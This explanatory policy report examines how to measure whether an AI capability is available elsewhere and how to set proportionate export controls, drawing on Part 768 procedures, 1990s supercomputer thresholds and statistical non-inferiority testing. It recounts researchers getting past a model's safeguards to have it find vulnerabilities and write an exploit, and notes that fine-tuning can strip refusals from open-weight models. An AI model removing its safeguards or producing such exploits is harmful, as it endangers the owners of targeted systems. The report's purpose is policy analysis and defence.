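# Measuring how widely an AI capability is available, and setting proportionate controls by the result

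## What availability means and why controls depend on it

In AI governance, the availability of a capability is the extent to which people and organisations other than the model's developer can obtain it. Governments and AI companies now restrict who may use the most capable models, but these restrictions delay only those who cannot get the same help elsewhere. The main alternative is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, these trail the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, by less than a year. Anyone drafting a control therefore needs to know which capabilities are already available and who can use them in practice.

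### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A modern AI model, such as a language model that writes text and computer code, consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer sets the weights through training, in which software adjusts them little by little as the model processes a vast number of examples. Training is expensive, but someone who downloads the finished weights doesn't pay for it. Training Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, took 3.3 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most large models run). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost at around $6 million.

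With hosted access, a developer lets outsiders use a model without giving them the weights. Customers send requests to the provider's servers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The provider can monitor the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It loses these controls with an open-weight release, because users have their own copy of the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" for such models, since many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or code. Availability depends on the weights because they are enough to run the model and to change it.

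The ability to change a model matters because users can remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning, which is brief additional training on new examples, can undo those refusals with far less money and skill than it takes to build a model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied open weights in 2024, and its *Background* chapter includes a warning that hostile users can remove the safeguards and then distribute the altered model.

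Nobody can recall weights after publication. The developer can ask Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to take the files down, but that doesn't remove existing copies elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown request. Meta tried to limit who could use its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights leaked online. Licence terms also do little to control use. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users used the models anyway.

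Some control remains after a model's weights are public. As NTIA points out, very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands can have some effect. Companies that specialise in hosting open models also know which models they serve, so a developer could agree with them on some monitoring. But Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy proposal in favour of more American open releases, describes a market in which any firm with servers can offer public weights to its customers and competition drives the price down. A customer refused by one host may therefore find another that accepts.

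### Release, availability and effective access

People arguing about AI controls often confuse release, availability and effective access. Release is the developer's act of publishing weights or opening a service on some set of terms. A capability is available if people other than the developer can obtain it by any route. A particular actor has effective access if it also has the hardware, money, skill and permissions to use the capability.

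A model can be released without becoming widely available. In June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners who do defensive cybersecurity. The release date of Mythos 5 is therefore a poor guide to when attackers could first have used its capabilities.

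In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) examine the gap between availability and effective access. They argue that debate has focused on whether developers publish weights and has neglected what people need to use them. They sort those needs along three axes: resourcing, technical usability and utility.

Resourcing covers hardware and running costs. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes of memory, while an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre GPU, holds 80 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that loading the model takes 11 of these chips. Leaving room for the longest inputs it accepts takes 12, which cost about $300,000 at early-2025 prices, before servers and electricity. Storing each weight in one byte may reduce quality, but it lowers the minimum to eight chips and $200,000. For DeepSeek v3, a Chinese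 open-weight model, they estimate at least $256,000.

They also list a much lower price for using DeepSeek v3 through its developer's hosted service, at $1.10 for a million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). Only users who insist on running the full model themselves, perhaps because they do not want a provider watching, have to pay for the hardware. Some distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1, which are small models trained to imitate the large one, can run on a personal computer.

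Technical usability is whether people can operate a system. It depends on chat interfaces, APIs, ready-made software, the ability to fine-tune, restrictions by age or country, and users' expertise. Usability can change without a new model. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of deepfake apps, in which somebody with the skill to run an image model wrapped it in a simple interface, so that others could use it without that skill. Minors then used the apps to make sexual images of other minors.

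Utility is how well the output serves the user's purpose, given the languages a model handles, the length of text it accepts, how recent its training data are, and whether it reads images. Of the four leading models that Solaiman and colleagues compared in early 2025, the two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accepted images and the two open-weight ones did not. A user who needed photographs analysed could not substitute either open-weight model, however well it handled text. None of the axes measures how good a model is at a given task, which requires separate tests, and an analyst still has to judge which barriers actually constrain each actor.

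### Marginal risk

Availability matters to a regulator because it sets the baseline for judging harm. The relevant quantity is what Kapoor and colleagues call marginal risk, the amount by which open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. In their standard example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the public internet. A study that shows the model can provide this information, but ignores that the internet can too, has not shown that releasing the model added any risk.

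Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources; describes the risk without open models; describes the defences without them; looks for evidence of the risk that open models add; asks how easily defenders could adapt; and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete, though they added that incomplete did not mean wrong.

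Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They rated it low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders had the same tools and could add language models to them, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. They rated the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual imagery of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but fine-tuned open models required no skill, ran on a laptop, and let users get around any guardrails.

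The cybersecurity verdict dates from February 2024 and is no longer current. It explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This is a developer's description of its own product, but it is enough to reopen the question, and the sixth step shows exactly where to do so.

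NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) applies the same standard, marginal risk, but defines it more strictly. To count as marginal, a risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies, and greater than the risk from weights already in public hands. The last condition reflects the fact that published weights cannot be recalled, so a restriction does the most good before publication. NTIA concedes that this creates a timing problem, because most evidence about what models can do comes from models already released, and proof of danger may arrive after the time to act has passed. The report therefore advises the government to track how long it takes for capabilities that appear in leading closed models to reach open ones.

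Marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model. The framework of Kapoor and colleagues doesn't provide a way to weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only threats that someone has already thought of. NTIA also says that the presence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to publish another. If each release becomes the baseline for the next, the tolerated level of risk can gradually rise, which matters for how regulators revise a threshold.

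### What each kind of control can reach

Export controls require a licence before a controlled item goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. They developed around goods, software and technical documents that cross a border. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the weights of a hosted American model stay in the United States while customers around the world use it. The US Commerce Department tried to close that gap on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, describes the claim that giving someone access to a model is an export as novel. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for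 everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 rule on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

In October 2026, China's government proposed a different boundary in draft controls on 40 technologies, many of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright prohibitions and 26 licence requirements. The draft covers core technologies behind the most advanced models, which could affect the future release of weights. However, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that, according to the commerce ministry, the controls would not cover access to certain AI services through APIs, websites and apps. The consultation runs until 15 November, and the final rules may differ.

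Release controls govern whether, when and in what form a developer publishes a model. A developer may stage a release over months, give weights only to vetted researchers, or follow the tiered scheme of Özcan and colleagues, which requires more evidence of safety for more open releases. All of these have to happen before publication.

Limits on hosted access apply while a service is running. They include identity checks, caps on use, blocks on certain countries, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. A provider can tighten or relax these limits from one day to the next, but they apply only to that provider's customers and also block some legitimate work. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier, it accepted that the model would refuse more harmless coding requests.

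### Proportionate control

A control is proportionate when the delay or reduction in harm it can still achieve justifies its burden. As substitutes spread, the control achieves less, but its burden on lawful users does not shrink. American export law contains a version of this idea. The U.S. Code makes it national policy to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for stated security and foreign-policy ends, and Congress recognised there that controls by one country alone generally work less well on items widely available from foreign sources. Older export regimes developed formal tests for that situation.

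Suppose a company hosts a model that can find exploitable flaws in the software that runs water pumps, and a government wants to require every foreign customer to hold a licence. Four hundred foreign utilities use the model to check their own pumps, and each would wait six weeks for a licence. If no other model can do the task, and a downloadable one is probably nine months away, the rule keeps the tool from foreign attackers for most of a year. Engineers can repair the pumps in that time, which justifies the six-week wait. If instead a downloadable model has done the task equally well since the spring, and several hosts offer it cheaply, the utilities still wait six weeks but the rule delays an attacker by only an afternoon.

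Real cases tend to be less clear, and the Fable 5 order is a debatable one. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese supplier of open-weight models, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order did harm without withholding anything an attacker could not get elsewhere. The Record reported that more than 100 security professionals signed a letter protesting that defenders were losing their best tools while Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind".

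The case against the order is weaker because Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The tests also covered only the few flaws in the Amazon report. Officials may have worried less about those flaws than about a bypass that would open up everything Mythos 5 can do, though according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic itself claims that this larger capability has no equal. The letter's signatories offered a lag of months as a reason to lift the order, but that is also the most time any such order could have gained.

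The two sides may have been measuring different things. To be useful in such a dispute, a measurement has to specify the capability, since "finds these vulnerabilities" and "attacks as well as Mythos 5" give opposite answers. It also has to specify who can get the capability, because a foreign intelligence service can buy a rack of GPUs, while a lone fraudster may need an app. It needs a separate date for hosted use and for downloading, because the two can start at different times. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Finally, the measurement has to name the route (a download, a third-party host, a rival's closed service or a way around the controlled model's safeguards), because a government or a provider can still close some routes and not others.

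## How earlier export controls tested for availability

Since the Cold War, American officials have used several tests to decide whether foreign buyers could get a controlled product elsewhere. Anyone who measures the availability of an AI capability needs to know which test will apply, because evidence that satisfies one may not satisfy another. The formal procedure for foreign availability requires officials to decide whether foreign suppliers can replace the American ones. A looser standard, which Congress added in 2018 for new technologies, requires them only to take foreign progress into account. Neither helps a regulator choose a numerical limit. The closest precedent for that is a method three researchers developed for supercomputers in the 1990s.

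### The foreign-availability procedure

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences, sets out the formal procedure in *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations. Part 768 covers goods, software and technology only where the government controls them for national-security reasons. Officials may consider availability outside this procedure for items controlled for foreign-policy reasons.

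Any company or individual can ask BIS at any time to remove a control because the item is available abroad. A company can also challenge the refusal of its own licence application within 90 days. Technical advisory committees, which advise the Commerce Secretary on particular kinds of controlled items, can start a review, but only for a list of "controlled countries" that includes China and Russia. The Secretary can start one without any request. When a request comes from outside, BIS opens the review once it has enough evidence to believe that the item may be available abroad.

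When an exporter successfully challenges a refusal, the Secretary approves only the items, quantities and countries in that application, and everyone else still needs a licence. The Secretary will not approve the shipment if it would itself defeat the control, because exporters could otherwise supply a country bit by bit with what the government meant to withhold. Removing the control takes a separate review.

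BIS can recommend a finding of foreign availability only if the evidence meets four criteria. One is that the item must be "available-in-fact", meaning the country in question makes it or can get it from a third country. An exporter can show this with sales receipts, shipping documents, local advertisements or a written statement from a foreign company that it legally can and would sell the item. For countries not on the controlled list, a product ordinarily doesn't count as available if buyers can get it only under a comparable licence from a government that cooperates with the United States on export controls.

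The item must also come from a non-US source, meaning a supplier outside US jurisdiction. BIS considers how much the item depends on US technology and what US parts it contains. Useful evidence includes a reputable report that the manufacturer has no financial or administrative link to a US company.

Foreign suppliers must have a sufficient quantity of the item, meaning enough to make the American control ineffective. A single foreign prototype would not qualify, however good it was. For a controlled country, a sufficient quantity is enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential. BIS considers serial production, foreign stocks, spare factory capacity and estimates of the country's needs.

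The last criterion is comparable quality. The foreign item must have the characteristics that the Commerce Control List, the official list of controlled items, specifies for the American one. It must also resemble the American item in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and "any other attribute relevant to the purpose" of the control. Exporters can submit as evidence a sample, operating manuals, users' records or a side-by-side evaluation by a producer, a buyer, a recognised expert or an independent laboratory. BIS warns that one piece of evidence is rarely enough for any criterion. It adds its own information, including intelligence from other agencies, and considers the source of each piece of evidence.

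### What follows from a positive finding

When an outside party requests a review, the Secretary must decide within four months of its start, and must notify that party and submit a public notice for publication within five months. A review started by an advisory committee has a 90-day deadline, and one started by the Secretary has no deadline. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the national-security control ends or the exporter gets the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason against it or the President intervenes. Ending a control for this reason also ends it for similar, less capable items. BIS can reopen the question when new evidence appears, and may then restore or remove a control.

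The President can keep a control despite a finding that foreign availability exists by issuing a National Security Override, on the ground that removing the control would harm national security. The override lasts six months, during which the US government must negotiate with the supplier's government to end the foreign availability. The President can extend it by up to 12 months, for a maximum of 18, by certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS must drop the licence requirement for the destinations under review. In most cases BIS must also publish the reasons for the override and an estimate of the economic impact. Exporters can appeal a finding that foreign availability does not exist, but they cannot appeal an override.

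### The current law and emerging technologies

Part 768 was still in the regulations on 26 June 2026, but its text is out of date. Its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and several steps require consultation with CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export-control committee, which the text calls "former". It also cites as its authority the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

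The replacement, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, keeps the central duty. The Commerce Secretary must set up a process to determine whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in quantities that make the control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity". But this clause sets no deadlines, gives no one a right to start a review and does not require the control to end. A company that relies on Part 768 today may therefore have to argue about whether that part's deadlines and remedies still bind the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the 2018 Act, unlike earlier export-control statutes, does not expire, so the duty has no end date.

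The 2018 Act adds a separate standard for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies that identify them must consider three factors: the technology's development in foreign countries, how controls may affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread to foreign countries. The agencies must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. The State Department then proposes that the relevant international regimes control the technology. If a regime has not listed it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral U.S. control. The three factors were unchanged in the U.S. Code as of April 2026.

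The 2018 standard is weaker than Part 768 because officials may consider an equal foreign product and still impose the control. It also admits more evidence, because "development" abroad includes a product that is still months away, while Part 768 requires one that buyers can already get. An estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is therefore relevant to the 2018 factors, but it cannot by itself prove foreign availability under Part 768.

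In the law-review note *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) applies the three factors to AI and concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. Cremean still argues that regulators should keep applying the factors, because changes in AI may justify controls later. Cremean also argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. If so, an exporter who thinks officials weighed the factors badly is unlikely to overturn the decision in court.

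### Upper and lower bounds for supercomputers

The supercomputer rules used a numerical limit so that exporters would know which machines required a special licence and strict safeguards against misuse. The United States and Japan, the main suppliers, began coordinating these controls in 1984. In 1991 they set the limit at 195 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second), which officials calculated from a machine's hardware. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that office workstations came to be classed as supercomputers. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already described fixed thresholds as obsolete. In late 1993 the two governments agreed on a limit of 1,500 Mtops, which was also out of date within two years.

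The Commerce and Defense departments then sponsored a study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), to put the threshold on a firmer basis. It started from three premises: some important security problems require high-performance computers, some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. If either of the first two is false, a control has no justification, and if the third is false, it can't work. The study quantified the first and third premises and left the second to policymakers and the intelligence community.

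The lower bound is the performance of the best machine that officials can't realistically control. Goodman and colleagues found it by comparing the most powerful computers in countries of concern with the most powerful Western ones that had become too widespread to track, and taking the higher performance. Russia, China and India built their own parallel computers, increasingly from Western chips, but the widespread Western machines were more powerful, so they set the bound.

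Goodman and colleagues judged whether a machine had become uncontrollable by its size, price and age, how many were in use, whether dealers sold it and how easily a customer could upgrade it. Manufacturers' estimates of how many installations they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The Silicon Graphics Challenge was uncontrollable by most of these criteria. Several thousand were in use, many had been sold through dealers, and a customer could buy a small one below the limit and add processors later without telling the manufacturer. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped, once many were in use and a second-hand market had formed.

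The upper bound is the computing power needed by the least demanding security-relevant use that still needs more than the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues asked people who did the work what the smallest computer they could do it on was, and it was often far less powerful than the one they had. Designing the F-22 fighter needed so little computing power that controlling top machines could not prevent it. Most of the roughly 600 research and testing uses in the study's data needed under 1,000 Mtops, and Goodman and colleagues concluded that the government had already lost control of the computing power for a very large share of them. Above the lower bound, one group of uses, which included processing some radar images and a ship's infrared search for incoming threats, began at about 7,000 Mtops. Another group, which included military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000 Mtops.

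A threshold is defensible only between the lower and upper bounds. A lower one would burden exporters without denying anyone the computing power, while a higher one would allow the export of machines that make a dangerous use possible. The study's figures show that this range moved quickly.

| Year | Lower bound (Mtops) | Next group of uses begins at (Mtops) | Defensible range (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|---|
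| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 4,200–7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 4,800–7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 7,600–10,000 |

In mid-1995 the limit was still 1,500 Mtops. A company exporting a 3,000-Mtops machine faced the special rules, although its customer could get more power from computers that nobody could track. The power available from such computers set the lower bound for a workable limit. Raising the limit to 6,000 would have exempted that sale while still restricting the 7,000-Mtops machines that the first group of uses required. Raising it to 9,000 would have been a mistake, because a hostile buyer could then have acquired an 8,000-Mtops machine for some of those uses. By 1997, however, the lower bound would have reached 7,600, above the 6,000 limit. A regulator would then have had to give up controlling uses that needed less than 7,600 and focus on the group that needed 10,000. Goodman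 and colleagues expected the lower bound to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, so controls on that group would soon have failed too.

Where to set the threshold within the range depends on policy. A cautious government can set it near the lower bound, to control everything it is able to. One that cares only about known dangerous uses can set it just below the upper bound, and one that also considers trade can look for a level with many potential sales but few dangerous uses below it. Goodman and colleagues recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year. They suggested that those who wanted looser controls could bear some of the burden of proving that a use had fallen below the lower bound.

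Both bounds rested on assumptions that could easily have been wrong. Workstation makers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's sales in its first two years, so a machine might become impossible to control after one year instead of two. In that case, thresholds between 5,000 and 7,000 would have started becoming obsolete in 1996. The figures for military uses came from American practice, and scientists with weaker computers might have found methods that needed less computing power.

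A harder problem was that Mtops measured one machine at a time. Users could link ordinary workstations into a cluster, and about two-thirds of the research and testing programmes the study examined could run adequately on one. Goodman and colleagues still left clusters out of the lower bound, because some tasks ran badly on them. That was reasonable for those tasks, but it made the published bound too low for any use a cluster could handle. Codebreaking was one such use, and Goodman and colleagues concluded that it could no longer justify a threshold.

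According to Georgia Tech's catalogue entry for *Building on the Basics*, the study formed much of the basis for the rule changes that President Clinton announced in October 1995. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later wrote that the study had found control too expensive below 7,000 Mtops, but the study put that lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops for mid-1995 and projected about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. Because a lower bound changes over time, it needs to be quoted with its date.

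The Commerce and Defense Departments later released a sequel by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). It concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. There were many military uses, but it had become hard to find one that strongly satisfied all three premises: it was extremely important, a country of concern would probably pursue it, and withholding controllable computers could seriously delay it.

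### The exemption for encryption

Encryption software is more like model weights than a supercomputer is, because anyone with a copy can make more. In November 1996 the government moved some encryption products from the Munitions List, which covers weapons, to the Commerce Control List, where Part 768 would normally have applied. A presidential memorandum issued the same day exempted those products from mandatory foreign-availability review, and BIS's regulations still contain the exemption.

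An exporter could therefore have proved that foreign encryption was as good and as plentiful as American encryption and still had no right to a decision under Part 768. The evidence could only persuade officials or Congress to relax the controls. A government could exempt model weights from an availability test in the same way, so an assessor should check whether the test covers them before collecting evidence for the four criteria.

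### Applying the criteria to model weights

Suppose BIS required a licence to export the weights of an American model, and the developer asked for a review because a Chinese open-weight model could do the same work. The developer could easily show availability in fact. For China, domestic production is enough. For other countries, the developer could show that people there can download the Chinese model's weights. BIS also accepts the supplier country's export laws as evidence, so China's draft controls of October 2026 could make availability harder to show for models that Chinese companies have not yet released.

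The non-US source criterion is harder to apply, because some open-weight models are American. A model published by Meta is not clearly a foreign item under Part 768, even if someone downloads it from a server in another country. The supercomputer method avoids this problem because it used American workstations to set its lower bound. An assessor working under Part 768 should therefore report foreign models separately from American ones. A Chinese model trained to imitate an American one might also raise questions, because BIS considers how far the foreign item depends on American technology.

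Sufficient quantity is barely a separate issue for model weights, because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost, whereas a factory needs time and materials to make another machine. Evidence about production lines and stocks therefore has no bearing on how many copies can be made. A shortage of chips could still limit how many people run the model, and an official might argue that this keeps the control effective. That argument concerns effective access, which can't be determined by counting copies.

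The override and the deadlines are also poorly suited to model weights. An override gives the government time to persuade a foreign supplier to stop selling, but once weights are public, talks could at most discourage the next release. Four months is a long time to wait for a decision when open-weight models are less than a year behind. The controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a review under Part 768 could easily have taken longer than that.

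Whether a capability counts as available then depends almost entirely on comparable quality. The side-by-side tests that Anthropic ran in the Fable 5 dispute are the kind of evidence BIS accepts, although BIS would consider that they came from the developer. Availability also depends on what the control is for.

Part 768 sets no threshold for this comparison. Suppose a controlled model finds 90 of 100 test vulnerabilities and writes working attacks for 60 of them, while an open-weight model finds 88 and writes working attacks for 15. The open-weight model is a good substitute if the control is on finding vulnerabilities, but not if it is on attacking systems, unless the actors the government is worried about can write the remaining attacks themselves.

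## Defining the capability and testing whether an available model has it

Before comparing a controlled model with a possible substitute, an assessor has to write down what the models must do, precisely enough that a model could fail. "Can find software flaws" is too vague to test, because most current language models can find some flaws in some code. An official who fears that a model can do this is presumably worried about something rarer.

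### From a worry to a testable statement

A testable statement has five parts. This is how an assessor might fill them in for the worry about software flaws.

| Part | What the assessor decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task class | What the model receives, and how hard the task is | Source code of widely used network software, with at least one serious flaw that nobody has published |
| Success criterion | What counts as done | The model names the faulty function and supplies an input that crashes the program when someone runs it |
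| Reliability | How often the model must succeed | On at least half of the programs |
| Budget | Money, tokens and time | $200 of computing per program, retries included |
| Assumed user | The skill and labour that people add | One programmer without security training, for one day |

A change to any of these can reverse the result. With the task class, for example, two models can perform equally well on known security flaws but very differently on unreported ones. Security researchers list known flaws in a public catalogue under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, so a model may have read about them during training. Finding an unreported flaw in code that experts have already searched carefully is much harder.

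The success criterion matters because language models also report flaws that don't exist. If any plausible report counts as a success, a model gets credit for writing convincingly. The assessor can confirm a reported crash without relying on anyone's judgement by running the input said to cause it. Where no such check is possible, the assessor should also count false alarms, because someone has to read each one.

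Reliability and budget should be considered together because a user can make up for low reliability by paying for more attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 15 percent of them will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 80 percent of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). If each attempt costs $3, those ten attempts cost $30 and give the user about the same chance of success as a single $30 attempt with a stronger model that succeeds 80 percent of the time. This doesn't hold if the user can't tell a success from a failure, or if the model fails for the same reason every time.

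How much human work the test may include depends on who is assumed to be using the model. A state hacking unit can repair a half-working program in an afternoon, while a lone extortionist without training may find the same program useless.

### When a substitute fails at the next step

Misuse usually takes several steps, and a model that can replace another at one step may be useless at the next. Anthropic distinguishes between such steps in cybersecurity, treating requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, because defenders make them too, and requests to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the first Mythos model, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, could do both. It found unknown flaws in heavily examined code and combined them into complete exploits by itself.

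Two models can be almost equally good at the first step of an attack but differ widely in how often they complete it. Suppose a controlled model finds a usable flaw in 90 percent of target systems, turns 70 percent of those flaws into working exploits, and gains full control of the machine with half of the exploits. It takes over 31.5 of every 100 targets (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.50). An open-weight model finds flaws in 88 percent of the targets, but turns only 25 percent of them into working exploits and gains full control with only 10 percent of those, so it takes over 2.2 of every 100. The models would score two percentage points apart on a test of finding flaws, even though the controlled model completes the whole attack about fourteen times as often.

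If a team can do the last two steps as well as the controlled model can, it takes control of 30.8 targets with the open-weight model, which makes that model an adequate substitute. Even a success rate of 2.2 in 100 may be enough for a criminal who has thousands of possible victims and doesn't care which one pays.

An assessor should test the whole sequence of steps where that is safe and affordable. It also helps to test each later step separately, by giving the model a finished version of the step before. Otherwise, if a model fails early, the assessor won't learn whether it could have done the later steps with a little help.

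### Running a matched test

Part 768 accepts side-by-side evaluations as evidence, but the assessor has to supply the method, beginning with which models and tools to test. The open-weight model with the best general reputation may not be the best at the task, so the test should include several open-weight models. It should also include the older tools that an attacker would otherwise use, and at least one model that the assessor expects to fail. If that model also passes, the tasks are too easy to distinguish between the others.

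The assessor then gives each candidate the same tasks, tools and budget. Equal token budgets show which model does more with the same amount of text. Equal spending better reflects the choice an attacker faces, because a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money. The assessor can report both results, but has to choose before seeing any scores which one will determine the finding.

Even under equal test conditions, a comparison is unfair if the assessor knows one model well and the others badly. Each model needs a comparable amount of elicitation, which means finding the prompts, settings and supporting software that bring out its best performance, using practice tasks that don't appear in the test. The assessor should also record refusals separately from failures. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing, so counting its refusals as inability understates what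 is available.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the assessor runs each task several times to measure how reliable the model is on those tasks. But running 100 problems four times gives little evidence of how the model would do on 300 new ones.

The assessor must also decide how much worse than the controlled model a substitute can be and still count as adequate. This allowance is the margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. Two methods are equivalent if the difference between them is smaller than the margin in both directions. Non-inferiority is a one-sided version of this test, which requires only that any shortfall in the new method be smaller than the margin. Availability calls for the one-sided test, because a substitute that outperforms the controlled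 model is also adequate.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, tells researchers to declare the margin, run the test, and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. If the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin, the new method is non-inferior. The guide warns against the common mistake of treating the absence of a statistically significant difference as proof that two methods are the same.

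The following invented results show why. In both tests, the margin is 10 percentage points, the controlled model solves 70 percent of the tasks, and the open-weight model solves 66 percent.

| Result | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models succeed | 62 | 248 |
| Only the controlled model succeeds | 8 | 32 |
| Only the open-weight model succeeds | 4 | 16 |
| Both fail | 26 | 104 |
| Open-weight score minus controlled score | −4 points | −4 points |
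| 95 percent interval | −10.7 to +2.7 | −7.4 to −0.6 |
| Finding | Undecided | Adequate substitute for this task |

The smaller test finds no significant difference, but the open-weight model could still be more than 10 points worse. The larger test finds a significant difference that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, gives a real example of the second result. It compared how 12 language models did in the two languages, with a margin of 10 points. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but it was never more than 4.8 points, so the paper treated the two versions as practically equivalent.

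A round margin such as 10 percentage points needs a justification. An attacker whose success rate falls from 70 to 60 percent has to make about 17 percent more attempts for each success, which is a minor obstacle. If the rate falls from 12 to 3 percent, the drop is slightly smaller in points, but the attacker needs four times as many attempts. When successes are rare, the margin should therefore be a ratio, such as "at least half as often".

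*What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) discusses what researchers can do if they did not set a suitable margin in advance. In a dispute over a control, the parties should agree on the margin before testing. If they already know that the gap is, say, seven points, the exporter will prefer a margin of 10 and the official a margin of five. They should also agree beforehand on what happens if the result is inconclusive, as it often will be in small tests of difficult tasks.

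The published result should include all four outcomes in the table, since two models with equal totals may solve different problems. Evaluators should look closely at the tasks that only the controlled model solved. If those are the tasks that lead to serious attacks, the other model is not a substitute, even if its average score is good.

### The Fable 5 episode

In the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, the parties never agreed on a capability to test. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

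Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling vulnerability reports, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic line, on open-source code with known CVEs and on new code in which they had planted flaws. On her account, therefore, the tests included no unknown flaws in software that people use.

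Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass on 11 June. Herrera and Nolan report that he also raised concerns about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. At least five more companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.

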